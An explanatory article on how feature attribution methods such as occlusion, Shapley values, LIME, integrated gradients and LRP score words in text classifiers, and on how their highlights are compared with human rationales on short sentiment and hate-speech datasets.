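# Evaluating whether feature attribution methods highlight human-plausible words in text classifiers

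## What does it mean for a highlighted word to be plausible?

A text classifier is a program that assigns a label to a piece of text, such as "positive" or "negative" to a film review, or "hate speech" to a social media post. Most current classifiers are neural networks with millions of learned parameters or more, and nobody can tell from those parameters why a particular review was labelled positive. Feature attribution methods, a common way to explain a prediction, score each word for its contribution to that prediction. A display then shows the top-scoring words in colour or bold. A popular way to check whether those words make a good explanation is to ask people which words justify the label and see how much their choices overlap with the method's.

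An imaginary film review labelled positive contains the sentence "The plot is thin but the acting is superb". A classifier reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words; here each of the nine words can be one token. An attribution method gives each token a score. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) represents these scores as a vector a = (a₁, …, aₙ), where aᵢ is the estimated importance of token xᵢ to the model's prediction. Some methods compute the scores by deleting words, and others by taking gradients through the network. The highlight is the set of tokens with the highest scores. If a method gives "superb" 0.6, "acting" 0.2 and every other word less, the highlight is "superb" alone when the display has room for one word, and both words when it has room for two.

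A human annotator, given the same sentence and label and asked which words justify the label, marks "acting is superb". Those three words are the human rationale. Many papers also use "rationale" for the words a machine selects, but Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, advise against it because the word suggests a human-like intent that the model may not have. They prefer "highlight" for the machine's selection.

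### Plausibility and faithfulness

Plausibility is how convincing people find an explanation. Faithfulness is how accurately the explanation reflects what the model relied on for its prediction. An explanation can have either property without the other. Judging plausibility requires the text, the label and a person, but no knowledge of the classifier's inner workings. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) criticizes many researchers for conflating the two properties or not saying which one they were testing.

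It is easy to construct an example of a highlight that is plausible but not faithful. Suppose most of the training reviews containing "but" happened to be positive, and the classifier learned that pattern. In a review containing both "superb" and "but", replacing "superb" with a neutral word leaves the prediction positive, while removing "but" turns it negative. A highlight on "superb" would look sensible to any reader but would misrepresent how this model made its prediction.

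Jacovi and Goldberg give a more elaborate case, also invented, which shows how a system could come to produce such highlights. In their system, a selector picks some words from the text, and a predictor classifies the text from those words alone. The selector has learned to imitate human rationales. In the example, a reviewer found a film about the history of Iran interesting and was only disappointed that it was so short. In the training data, "Iran" is more strongly associated with negative labels than "disappointed" is, and changing "Iran" to "Hawaii" would flip the prediction to positive. But people avoid naming a country as their reason for disliking a film. So the selector infers a negative label from "Iran" but gives the predictor the word "disappointed". The reader sees that innocent reason and cannot tell that "Iran" caused the prediction.

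How much a classifier depends on strongly charged words has to be measured, and it can be less than a reader would expect. *UNMASK* (2026), which presents a method for finding and testing shortcuts in text classifiers, applied it to IMDB, a large collection of film reviews. It found groups of charged words, such as superlatives and the vocabulary of criticism, that were strongly associated with one label, each with an odds ratio of at least 4.3. When it tested eight of these patterns for a causal effect on BERT, a widely used language model, the predictions moved by an average of 0.67 percentage points. On single sentences from reviews, the average was 0.26 points over five patterns. These averages cover whole word lists, so a particular "superb" may still largely determine a prediction, but the fact that the word looks charged is not evidence that it does.

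The same collection also has cases where an attribution can be faithful without being plausible. If the example sentence ended with "7/10", a classifier could rely mostly on that number instead of the prose. *Understanding Text Classification Data and Models Using Aggregated Input Salience* (2022) found such a rating in at least 12% of IMDB reviews. *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* (2021) tested BERT's use of ratings on 100 reviews that all contained one. Deleting the rating flipped 9% of the predictions. Replacing it with ten minus the original flipped 34%, and replacing it with the opposite extreme (1 for a positive review, 10 for a negative one) flipped 38%. The attribution method integrated gradients ranked a number from 1 to 10 among its top five tokens in 78% of these reviews, compared with 1.7% for a random choice.

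*Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)* (2020) found the same behavior with a different kind of experiment. It used a program that searches for the smallest rewording that changes a classifier's prediction. In one review full of praise, the program changed only "7/10" to "4/10", and the prediction went from positive to negative. The classifier had 95.9% accuracy on the test reviews.

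For a review like that, a highlight on "7/10" correctly shows what the model relied on, but it would look odd next to the annotator's "acting is superb". Some annotators might mark the rating too, since it tells a reader what the reviewer thought. Researchers call it an artifact because they meant the task to be about inferring sentiment from prose. Most predictions did not flip even after the most drastic change of rating, so the same highlight may explain one prediction well and another poorly.

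### Who wants which property

A developer looking for errors needs faithfulness first. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) describes the usual procedure, which is to compare the model's behaviour with human rationales and look for patterns that are too simple, such as an argument classifier's reliance on the vocabulary of particular topics. The developer hopes to find a mismatch, because a highlight on "7/10" points to a fault that a highlight on "superb" would hide. But Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying VXAI*, a review of 362 publications on evaluating explanations, point out that people cannot confidently tell whether an unexpected explanation comes from a flawed model or a flawed explanation method. Without independent reason to trust the method, the developer may try to repair a model that was working.

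Even a faithful highlight can be hard to use. In a small study of film reviews in *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts*, nine graduate students looked for artificial cues that the researchers had inserted into the training data. The students named the right cue 31.6% of the time with highlights from integrated gradients, and 47% of the time with a method that also drew on influential training examples. Because the researchers knew the right answer, they didn't need to ask whether the highlights looked reasonable.

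Plausible highlights can mislead people who are deciding whether to rely on a prediction, because people tend to trust a model more when the highlighted words fit what they already expected. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation to be the model's actual reasoning. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case.

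They also show that an unfaithful explanation can be useful. A system could highlight random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust predictions with highlighted commas, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlights would never reflect the model's reasoning. Improvement in users' decisions is therefore worth measuring, but it doesn't show that an explanation is faithful.

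Users may also want explanations in ordinary sentences, which no form of highlighting offers. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026) studied explanations for a detector of fake reviews. Participants often had to do extra work to interpret word highlights, and one complained of being unable to find the reason among all the highlighted words. They responded better to explanations in ordinary sentences. They said the detail and coherence of these explanations made them trust the system more, though this is a benefit only if the trust was warranted.

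Annotators are a different kind of user. They read documents all day to label them, and a highlight helps if it leads them to the relevant passage, even if it doesn't reflect how a model made its prediction. The highlights may not come from a model at all. *POTATO* (2022), a text annotation tool, highlights keywords. Its developers found it slightly faster than a rival tool on long documents, where the relevant passage may be one sentence in thirteen, but not on short ones. In *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization* (2019), annotators checking summaries against their source articles took 178 seconds on average with model-generated highlights and 225 without. That paper also acknowledges that the highlights could have biased how annotators saw the task. Such bias matters if researchers later treat the annotators' own markings as an independent standard.

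### From training data to yardstick

Human rationales began as a way to train better classifiers. Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007), in *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, reasoned that a learning algorithm has to work out which of thousands of words were responsible for a label, while a person who has just read the text could point them out. They used 2,000 film reviews, half of them positive. Their guidelines asked annotators to mark words and phrases that showed why someone should or shouldn't see the film. One of the researchers marked 1,800 reviews, averaging between eight and nine passages per review. Marking rationales took most annotators about twice as long as giving the label alone.

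The training method made "contrast" examples by deleting rationales. For the example sentence, deleting "acting is superb" leaves "The plot is thin but the". Write x for the full sentence, v for the shortened one and w for the weights of a linear classifier. Training then asked, for a positive text, that

w · x − w · v ≥ μ,

where μ is a margin set in advance. In words, the classifier should be noticeably less sure of "positive" once the annotator's evidence has gone. With 1,600 training reviews, accuracy rose from 88.5% to 92.2%, which removes about a third of the errors.

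In a side experiment in the same paper, a classifier trained on reviews with the rationales removed did worse than one trained on the full reviews, and one trained on the rationales alone did worse still. The text that the annotator left unmarked held a good deal of usable evidence, so a classifier can perform well while relying on words that no person marked.

Zaidan and Eisner (2008), in *Modeling Annotators*, treat a rationale as a hint about what a good classifier should use. Their model multiplies two probabilities, p(y | x, θ) for the label y of a text x and p(r | x, y, θ, φ) for the annotator's markings r. Here θ stands for the classifier's parameters and φ for the annotator's habits, such as a preference for marking long passages or a reluctance to stop in the middle of a phrase. The markings are a noisy signal of the θ that a learner would reach with unlimited training data. On this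 view, a rationale carries no information about what an existing classifier, trained on finite and messy data, uses.

Researchers then began to compare the same kind of annotation with model output. *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (2016) trained networks to extract short passages from beer reviews as reasons for their predictions, and compared the passages with sentences that people had marked as describing the beer's appearance, smell or palate. Between 80% and 96% of the extracted text fell within the marked sentences.

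*ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) made the comparison with human rationales standard. The benchmark put seven datasets with human rationales, including the film reviews from Johns Hopkins, into one format and supplied common measures of agreement. Its tasks ranged from judging the findings of clinical trials to deciding whether one sentence follows from another. DeYoung and colleagues added separate measures of faithfulness and stated explicitly that agreement with people doesn't establish that a model relied on the highlighted words. Wiegreffe and Marasović (2021) counted 65 datasets of human explanations of various kinds in their survey, *Teach Me to Explain*. They list three uses for these datasets: as extra training signal, as examples for models that learn to explain themselves, and as a test of plausibility.

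### Two senses of the word

Researchers use "plausibility" in two senses. The first is how convincing people find an explanation. *Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations* (2025) uses this definition, and researchers test for it by showing people explanations and asking whether they find them convincing. The second is overlap with human rationales. Wiegreffe and Marasović describe the common practice of treating a model's highlight as more plausible the more it overlaps with the human one. Sun more carefully calls such agreement a proxy for plausibility.

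Some studies measure both senses of plausibility. *Cross-Modal Rationale Transfer for Explainable Humanitarian Classification on Social Media* (2026) scores the words its model extracts from tweets against human rationales, and separately asks people whether those words help them identify the right class. Others combine the two senses. In *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026), on hate speech, raters use a single five-point plausibility scale to judge both whether the highlighted words make sense and whether they would have selected similar ones.

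Those questions can have different answers. A highlight on "superb" alone covers only one of the annotator's three words, but most readers would accept it as a reason for calling the example sentence positive. A highlight on "acting is" covers two of the three, but readers would not accept it as a reason.

The gap is wider when the classifier makes a mistake. Suppose it labels the sentence negative and the highlight falls on "thin". Jacovi and Goldberg count an explanation as plausible if it is convincing as support for the model's prediction, whether or not that prediction is correct, and "thin" is quite a convincing reason for a negative label. But the annotator was justifying the correct label, positive, and marked "acting is superb", so the highlight and the annotation have no words in common.

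## How do attribution methods give each word a score?

An attribution method starts with a trained classifier, a text and a label. The classifier computes a number f(x) from the text, with higher numbers meaning more support for that label. The method then divides this number among the tokens. Methods that delete words need only the classifier's outputs, while those that take gradients also need access to its parameters.

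A made-up classifier, small enough to work out by hand, shows where the methods part ways. It scores "The plot is thin but the acting is superb" for the label "positive" as

f = 2·superb − 1·thin + 1·(superb × but) + 0.3·acting + 0.2·plot + 0.1·is₂,

where each word counts as 1 if it is present and 0 if it is absent, and is₂ is the second "is". The other three words have no effect. The product term is 1 only when "superb" and "but" are both there, as if the classifier had learned that praise after a "but" deserves extra weight. The full sentence scores 2.6 and an empty text scores 0. Most of the words add a fixed amount whatever else is in the sentence, so the methods below agree on them. They differ over who gets the 1 point from the product term.

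### Methods that remove words

Occlusion removes one word at a time and records how far the score falls:

φᵢ = f(x) − f(x without word i),

where φᵢ is the attribution score of word i. A text of n words takes n + 1 runs of the classifier. Removing "superb" takes the toy score from 2.6 to −0.4, because the product term disappears along with the 2 points, so "superb" gets 3. Removing "but" costs 1 point. Removing "thin" raises the score by 1, so "thin" gets −1. With 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 for the three minor words, the attributions add up to 3.6, which is 1 more than the sentence scored. Either deletion destroys the product term, so occlusion credits that point in full to both words.

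Redundant words cause the opposite error. If a review contained both "superb" and "brilliant", and either one was enough for the classifier, deleting just one of them would not change its output, so both would get a score of 0.

Shapley values come from the theory of cooperative games, where they divide a joint payoff among the players. Applied to a text, the procedure starts with no words and adds them one at a time, in every possible order. A word's score is the average change in f at the moment it joins:

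φᵢ = (1/n!) Σ [f(P and i) − f(P)],

where the sum runs over all n! orderings and P is the set of words that come before i in each one. In half of the orderings "superb" arrives before "but" and adds 2. In the other half it arrives after "but" and adds 3, because it completes the pair. Its average is 2.5. In the same way "but" adds either 0 or 1, and gets 0.5.

These scores add up to exactly 2.6, the difference between the classifier's scores for the full text and the empty text. The scores add up to this difference for any classifier, because the steps in each ordering go from the empty text's score to the full text's, and averaging over orderings keeps the same sum. Researchers call this property completeness. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of the mathematics behind these methods, presents Shapley's 1953 result that only one way of dividing the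 payoff satisfies completeness and three other conditions. The three conditions are that words with interchangeable roles get equal scores, that a word that never changes the result gets 0, and that if a classifier's score is a weighted sum of two other classifiers' scores, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs.

Calculating exact Shapley values takes a lot of computing time because each additional word doubles the number of subsets. The nine-word sentence already has 512. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit for exact calculation at about 20 features. Shapley value sampling averages over a random sample of word orderings, which takes about one model run per word for each ordering. KernelSHAP estimates the same values with a weighted linear regression on randomly masked texts. *EvalxNLP* (Dhaini, Hussain and colleagues, 2025), a toolkit for comparing attribution methods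 on text, uses a faster variant called Partition SHAP.

LIME also masks random sets of words, but its aim is to imitate the classifier near one text with a simpler model. It looks for the linear function g(z) = φ₀ + Σ φᵢzᵢ that minimises

Σ π(z) · (f(text under mask z) − g(z))²,

where zᵢ is 1 if the mask keeps word i and 0 if it hides it, and π(z) gives more weight to masked texts that resemble the original. Many versions add a penalty that keeps g simple. The coefficients φᵢ are the attributions. On the toy classifier the outcome depends on how many words the masks leave in. If each word stays in with probability p, independently of the others, and all masks count equally, an unpenalised regression on enough masks gives "superb" 2 + p and "but" p. With p = 0.5 the result matches the Shapley values. With p = 0.9 it is 2.9 and 0.9, close to occlusion. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021),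 in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, ran LIME with 100, 1,000 and 3,000 masked texts per example and found that most of the gain came from the step to 1,000.

All of these methods run the classifier on texts with missing words, such as "The plot is thin but the acting is". The classifier may never have been trained on such texts, so part of the change in score may come from the text being incomplete. An alternative is to average the prediction over realistic texts that share the remaining words. Sarpong and Commey point out that this gives different Shapley values whenever words tend to occur together, as they do in real sentences.

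### Methods that use gradients

The gradient of f with respect to an input is the rate at which the score would change if that input changed slightly. We can compute gradients for the toy classifier by letting each word take any value between 0 and 1. The gradient for "superb" is then 2 + but, which equals 3 at the full sentence, and the gradient for "but" is 1. These match the occlusion scores because the toy score is linear in each word when the other words are held fixed. Real networks are nonlinear, so the two methods can differ a great deal on them.

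Gradient times input multiplies each input's gradient by its value. In a linear classifier, the gradient is the weight, so the product is exactly what the input contributed. In the toy case, every word has the value 1, so the multiplication changes nothing.

A gradient measures only how the output responds to very small changes in the input, and this response may be close to zero when the network already gives its answer a high probability. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) illustrates this with the function f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so x gets no credit, even though the output would be 0 if x were 0.

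Their remedy, integrated gradients, collects gradients all the way from a baseline input x′, which stands for the absence of information, to the actual input x:

φᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

As α goes from 0 to 1, the input moves in a straight line from the baseline to the text. For the flat function above, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. The integral is 0.5, and multiplying by x = 2 gives the full credit of 1. For the toy classifier, with a baseline of all words at 0, the gradient for "superb" at point α is 2 + α, which averages 2.5. The gradient for "but" is α, which averages 0.5. The attributions again add up to 2.6. Completeness holds because adding up the rates of change along a path gives the total change between its ends.

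A computer approximates the integral with a sum over m steps. On the toy classifier, the sum that Sundararajan and colleagues use exceeds the correct total of 2.6 by 1/m. It gives 2.65 with 20 steps and 3.6 with one step, where the method is the same as gradient times input. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps are enough in most applications, and they advise developers to check that the attributions add up to the difference between the classifier's outputs at the two ends of the path. In *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers*, Aghababaei, Nikadon and colleagues (2025) use this check to measure error, expressing the gap as a fraction of the correct total.

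Integrated gradients and Shapley values agree on the toy classifier but not in general. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of min(x₁, x₂) with a zero baseline and inputs of 1 and 3. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to x₁ because x₁ is the smaller value along the whole path from the baseline to the input. Shapley values split the credit equally because raising either input alone leaves the output at zero. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for one answer "somewhat subjective".

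Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, starts with f(x) at the output and passes it back through the network one layer at a time. A unit j that has received relevance Rⱼ divides it among its inputs in proportion to what they fed into it:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) · Rⱼ, with zᵢⱼ = xᵢwᵢⱼ,

where xᵢ is the activation of unit i and wᵢⱼ is the weight of its connection to j. The total stays the same at every layer. Variants of the rule add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by nearly zero, or favour positive contributions.

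LRP's result depends on how the network is wired, not only on the toy formula. Suppose a hidden unit computes the product term as max(0, superb + but − 1), which is 1 only when both words are present. LRP assigns this unit 1 point of relevance and splits it equally between the words, so "superb" ends with 2.5 and "but" with 0.5. A unit that computed max(0, 2·superb + but − 2) would give the same score for every set of words, but LRP would split its point two to one in favor of "superb". Integrated gradients would shift in the same way, because the two units differ at the fractional values along the path, which no real text produces. Occlusion and Shapley values would not change.

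Sundararajan and colleagues construct two networks with identical outputs for every input, including fractional ones. Integrated gradients gives both networks the same attributions, but LRP does not. They consider LRP's differing attributions a defect because training could have produced either network. Sarpong and Commey limit their claim that LRP is consistent across equivalent networks to its standard rules and particular architectures.

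Comparisons often include two related methods, DeepLIFT and guided backpropagation. DeepLIFT passes back the difference between each unit's activation and its activation on a reference input, so a word can still get credit where the gradient is zero. However, it can give different scores for two networks that compute the same function. Guided backpropagation computes gradients but discards the negative ones at each ReLU, a common type of unit, keeping only signals that raise the score.

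### Attention weights

Most current language models are transformers. Each layer of a transformer rebuilds the representation of every token as a weighted mixture of the representations of all tokens. The attention weights are the proportions of that mixture. The network already computes them, so obtaining them takes no extra computation, and a large weight can look like a sign of importance.

But an attention weight measures how much of one representation goes into another, whatever the effect on the label. The weights are never negative, so they cannot show that "thin" counted against "positive", and the same weights would serve as the explanation for either label. In deeper layers, the representation at the position of "superb" already contains material from its neighbours. A method called attention rollout tries to trace the mixture back to the original words. It averages each layer's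 matrix of weights A with the identity matrix I, which stands for the part of a representation that passes through unchanged, and multiplies the results across layers:

(A₁ + I)/2 × (A₂ + I)/2 × … × (A_L + I)/2.

Researchers usually take the values for the special token at the start of the text, whose final representation is the classifier's input. Rollout still leaves out everything the network does besides mixing information between tokens.

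### What the methods cost

The table compares the methods on the toy sentence. The LIME row uses masks that keep each word half the time, and the LRP row uses the unit that splits its relevance equally. The sums include the 0.6 points for "acting", "plot" and the second "is".

| Method | What the score of a word measures | Computation for n words | superb | but | thin | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
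| Occlusion | Change in f when only this word goes | n + 1 runs | 3 | 1 | −1 | 3.6 |
| Shapley values | Average change in f when this word joins others | 2ⁿ runs, or about n per sampled ordering | 2.5 | 0.5 | −1 | 2.6 |
| LIME | Weight of the word in a linear imitation of f | Often 1,000 runs or more | 2.5 | 0.5 | −1 | 2.6 |
| Gradient, gradient × input | Effect of a tiny change at the full text | One run and one backward pass | 3 | 1 | −1 | 3.6 |
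| Integrated gradients | Effect of small changes between baseline and text | 20 to 300 runs with backward passes | 2.5 | 0.5 | −1 | 2.6 |
| LRP | Share of the output passed back to the word | One run and one backward pass | 2.5 | 0.5 | −1 | 2.6 |
| Attention weights | Share of the word in the network's mixtures | Nothing extra | – | – | – | – |

Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020), in *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*, measured how many arithmetic operations several of these methods use. With BERT on pairs of short sentences, occlusion used about 12 times as many as the plain gradient, and Shapley value sampling about 330 times as many. On the much longer film reviews that Zaidan and colleagues had annotated, the ratios to the plain gradient were about 120 for occlusion, 750 for LIME and 4,500 for Shapley value sampling. An evaluation on long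 documents may therefore leave out the removal methods, or run them with too few samples, because of the computation they require rather than their quality.

### Settings that change the highlight

The name of a method, such as "gradients" or "LIME", is not enough to determine which words a reader would see highlighted. The toy classifier treats a word as a single number, but a real network represents each token by a long vector called an embedding, with 768 numbers in the standard version of BERT. The gradient for a token is a vector of the same length, and researchers have to choose how to turn it into one score. That choice can change both the size and the sign of the score. For an invented gradient with only two components, 0.6 and −0.8, the sum of the absolute values (the L1 norm) is 1.4, the length of the vector (the L2 norm) is 1, and the mean is −0.1. Gradient times input usually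 takes the dot product with the token's embedding, and if that embedding is (1, 0.5), the result is 0.2.

Norms lose the sign, so a word that counts against the label looks the same as one that counts for it. Large components of opposite sign can cancel in a mean. Atanasova and colleagues suspect that this explains why the averaged versions of their gradient methods did so badly. Bastings and colleagues also found means much worse than norms at locating words they had planted in BERT's training data.

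Signs also matter when the software picks the top words. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) ranks features by the absolute value of their scores, which suits the question of what influenced the model in either direction. Bastings and colleagues rank them by contribution towards the prediction. With the Shapley values of the toy sentence, the top two words are "superb" and "thin" under the first convention and "superb" and "but" under the second. A comparison with human rationales would therefore score different words even if the method and the model stayed the same.

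The choice of baseline can also move credit between words. For text, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend an embedding of all zeros, arguing that training tends to give unimportant words short vectors. No actual word has that embedding. Aghababaei and colleagues tested it on RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, against baselines filled with the mask token, the padding token or the average embedding. They kept the special tokens at the start and end of the text unchanged so that these would receive no credit. In the toy classifier, a baseline containing only "but" still scores 0, so the integrated gradients scores still add up to 2.6. However, "superb" now gets 3 and "but" gets 0, because "but" is the same at both ends of the path. Sarpong and Commey show the same effect with a product of two features, and conclude that each answer is valid for the comparison it describes.

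Bastings and colleagues found that the choice of baseline strongly affected the results for BERT, while increasing the number of steps from 100 to 1,000 had little effect. LIME requires a similar choice of what to put in place of a hidden word. Bastings and colleagues mostly got better results with the token for unknown words than with the mask token, perhaps because the mask token doesn't appear when BERT is trained on the classification task.

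Developers also choose whether f is a probability or the raw score, called a logit, that the network converts into one. For two labels the conversion is p = 1/(1 + e^(−f)), which turns the toy score of 2.6 into a probability of 0.93. Occlusion on the logit gives "but" a score of 1 and "thin" a score of −1. On the probability, "but" gets 0.10 and "thin" only −0.04, because a probability of 0.93 can rise by at most 0.07. With two labels, the choice doesn't affect the plain gradient's ranking, because the conversion multiplies every word's gradient by the same factor, p(1 − p). That factor changes along the path used by integrated gradients, so the ranking can change. This is consistent with Bastings and colleagues' observation that integrated gradients was the only gradient method to give noticeably different results with probabilities.

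Finally, the classifier's tokens may not be the words that people mark. Suppose a model splits "superb" into two pieces with scores of 1.5 and 1. Adding them gives the word 2.5 and preserves completeness. Averaging gives 1.25, and taking the maximum gives 1.5. With scores that cannot be negative, such as norms, adding favours rare and long words because they have more pieces. Occlusion can remove the pieces separately or together, and the results can differ for the same reason as in the earlier example of "superb" and "but".

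### How much the methods disagree

Bastings and colleagues show how much the methods can disagree. They applied four of them to one BERT sentiment classifier and one sentence from a film review. The token "eastwood" had the highest score in the sentence under the L2 norm of the gradient, the lowest under gradient times input and LIME, and a middling score under integrated gradients. A developer checking whether the classifier had learned to associate certain names with certain labels could have found support for either answer.

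Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022), in *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, measured disagreement on a larger scale. They trained DistilBERT (a smaller version of BERT) and a BiLSTM (an older type of network that reads text word by word in both directions) on five datasets. For 500 test examples per dataset and trained model, they ranked all tokens by each method's scores and compared the rankings with Kendall's τ. This measure is the share of token pairs that two methods put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for unrelated rankings.

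On single sentences from film reviews, the τ between integrated gradients and DeepLIFT was 0.87 for the BiLSTM and 0.05 for DistilBERT. Between integrated gradients and LIME, it was 0.50 and 0.29. Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP both approximate Shapley values, the first building on integrated gradients and the second on DeepLIFT, and the τ between them was 0.81 for the BiLSTM and 0.04 for DistilBERT. Attention agreed weakly with every other method on both networks. In an earlier version of the study, *Order in the Court* (2021), Neely and colleagues averaged τ over all datasets, leaving out attention and pairs in which one method is built on the other. The mean was 0.43 for the BiLSTM and 0.11 for DistilBERT.

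Readers could still see similar highlights despite such low numbers. Neely and colleagues show a sentence for which nearly all methods coloured roughly the same words, including "technically", although the average τ was 0.01. Most words in a sentence matter little, and their order is close to arbitrary, but τ is calculated from all of them. If two methods agreed on the top word of an n-word text and ordered the rest independently, the expected τ would be only 2/n, or 0.1 for a sentence of 20 words, about the average length in this dataset. Several pairs of methods fell below even that for DistilBERT, so they probably didn't share a top word in most sentences. A more direct test is to count how many of the top k words two methods share. Neely and colleagues report that Krishna and colleagues, who introduced such counts, also found widespread disagreement using them.

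These experiments used models that are small by current standards, but the formulas also apply to a large language model used as a classifier. In that case, f is the model's score for the word "positive" as its answer, and the words of the instructions receive attributions along with those of the review. The removal methods also work when a company offers access only to a model's outputs, though each of their many runs then costs more. Dhaini and colleagues tried eight methods on film reviews with XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual model far smaller than today's chatbots, and no method did best on all three of faithfulness, simplicity and agreement with people.

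Disagreement alone doesn't show which method is wrong, or whether any is. Methods disagree partly because they make different comparisons, as with the 3 and the 2.5 for "superb". Neely and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop judging one method by its correlation with another. In 2021 they recommended diagnostic tests instead, and in 2022 they suggested having people check whether the explanations fit human intuition for the task, possibly alongside such tests. For the sentence with "eastwood", most people would probably prefer a method that ranked the name low, since a name is no reason to call a film good or bad, but that would be the wrong choice if the classifier had learned to rely on the name.

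## Why are short texts with a clear positive or negative label used as the test?

The sentence with "eastwood" comes from SST-2, a collection of single sentences from film reviews, each labelled positive or negative. Researchers often use texts like these to compare highlights with human rationales. The task is polarised: its labels are opposites, and a few strongly charged words often determine the label. Short polarised texts make the comparison much easier, though many real classifiers are used on longer documents and for subtler distinctions.

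### The case for them

A comparison with human rationales only works if people can point to the words that justify a label, and charged words are easy to point to. According to *Semantic Sentiment Analysis of Twitter Data* (2017), an overview of the field, a tweet's overall sentiment can be worked out from its emotional words, phrases and emoticons. Hate speech has an even more concentrated vocabulary. For *HateXplain* (2020), Mathew, Saha and colleagues had crowdworkers label about 20,000 social media posts as hateful, offensive or normal, and mark the words that justified the first two labels. The three most common content words in the hateful rationales appear in 30% of all hateful posts, and the top three in the offensive rationales appear in 47% of all offensive posts. Part of this concentration arises because the researchers found the posts by searching for words on a list.

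Annotators can also mark opinions quickly. When DeYoung and colleagues paid people to mark all the evidence in a document, a film review took five minutes on average. A Wikipedia article with a yes-or-no question took 21 minutes, and a report of a clinical trial took a medical professional 31. Length explains only part of the difference, since the Wikipedia articles had 800 to 1,500 tokens, at most about twice as many as the average review, but took four times as long to mark. A reader probably recognises praise on sight, but has to check evidence for an answer against the question.

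Short texts also make it easier to collect complete rationales, because an annotator can consider every word. DeYoung and colleagues treat the rationales for pairs of short sentences as more or less complete by default. For the film reviews, they had to collect new rationales because the original annotators hadn't necessarily marked all the evidence.

A reader can take in a whole sentence and its highlighted words at once, but this gets harder as more words are highlighted. Bastings and colleagues doubt that a person could spot even a simple grammatical pattern among a dozen highlighted words.

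Short texts also reduce the computation that removal methods need, and they fit into BERT, which reads at most 512 tokens. *Exploring the Trade-off Between Model Performance and Explanation Plausibility of Text Classifiers* (Resck, Raimundo and Poco, 2024) cut its film reviews to that length. The reviews averaged 742 words, so one of average length lost at least 230, and the highlights could not match any human rationales in the missing text.

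Two opposed labels also make the sign of a score easy to interpret. The probabilities of "positive" and "negative" add up to 1, so a drop in one is an equal rise in the other. Deleting "superb" from the toy sentence lowers the probability of "positive" from 0.93 to 0.40 and raises that of "negative" from 0.07 to 0.60. With a third label, "neutral", most of the lost 0.53 could go there, and we could infer little from the score for "positive" about how the word affects "negative". For their main experiments, Resck and colleagues dropped the neutral tweets from one dataset and the offensive posts from *HateXplain*, which left two labels in each.

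Researchers sometimes have few datasets to choose from. *Disagreeing Rationales* used two hate speech datasets partly because so few datasets for subjective tasks have token-level rationales. In *Subsentence extraction from text using coverage-based deep learning language models*, Lim, Sa and colleagues (2021) believed that their collection of tweets was the only one that marked which part of a text carries the sentiment, although Zaidan and colleagues had published their annotated film reviews in 2007.

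### How short the texts are

The datasets in these comparisons differ more in length than the phrase "short texts" suggests. The table gives the average number of tokens per text. Counts for the same dataset can vary between papers because researchers split texts into tokens in different ways. The figures for SST, the source of SST-2, come from *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (Carton, Rathore and Tan, 2020).

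| Dataset | Text | Labels | Tokens per text | Tokens marked | Share marked | Source of counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | Sentence from a film review | Positive, negative | 19.3 | 6.5 | 34% | Carton and colleagues |
| Tweet Sentiment Extraction | Tweet | Positive, negative, neutral | 20.5 | 9.99 | 49% | Atanasova and colleagues |
| HateXplain | Social media post | Hateful, offensive, normal | 23.4 | 5.5 | 23% | Mathew and colleagues |
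| e-SNLI | Pair of sentences | Entailment, contradiction, neutral | 27.4 | 5.3 | 19% | Atanasova and colleagues |
| IMDB | Full film review | Positive, negative | About 200 | None in the original release | – | Bastings and colleagues |
| Zaidan's film reviews | Full film review | Positive, negative | 834.9 | 56.18 | 7% | Atanasova and colleagues |

A full review in Zaidan's dataset is about 40 times as long as a sentence from SST, so results on the two shouldn't be pooled as "sentiment". The dataset names are also easy to confuse. Atanasova and colleagues call Zaidan's reviews "Movie Reviews" in their data description but "IMDB" in their result tables. The IMDB dataset that Bastings and colleagues used is a different collection, with reviews about a quarter as long as Zaidan's.

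The 49% for tweets is misleading too. Resck and colleagues point out that the rationale for a neutral tweet is usually the whole tweet. In their version of the data, annotators marked an average of 9.2 of 17.0 tokens with the neutral tweets included and 4.7 of 17.5 without them. These averages and the number of tweets in each version imply that a typical neutral tweet has about 16 tokens, nearly all of them marked. Even a randomly chosen highlight agrees with such a rationale. Neutral tweets make up 40% of the collection, so they can raise a method's average considerably without testing the method.

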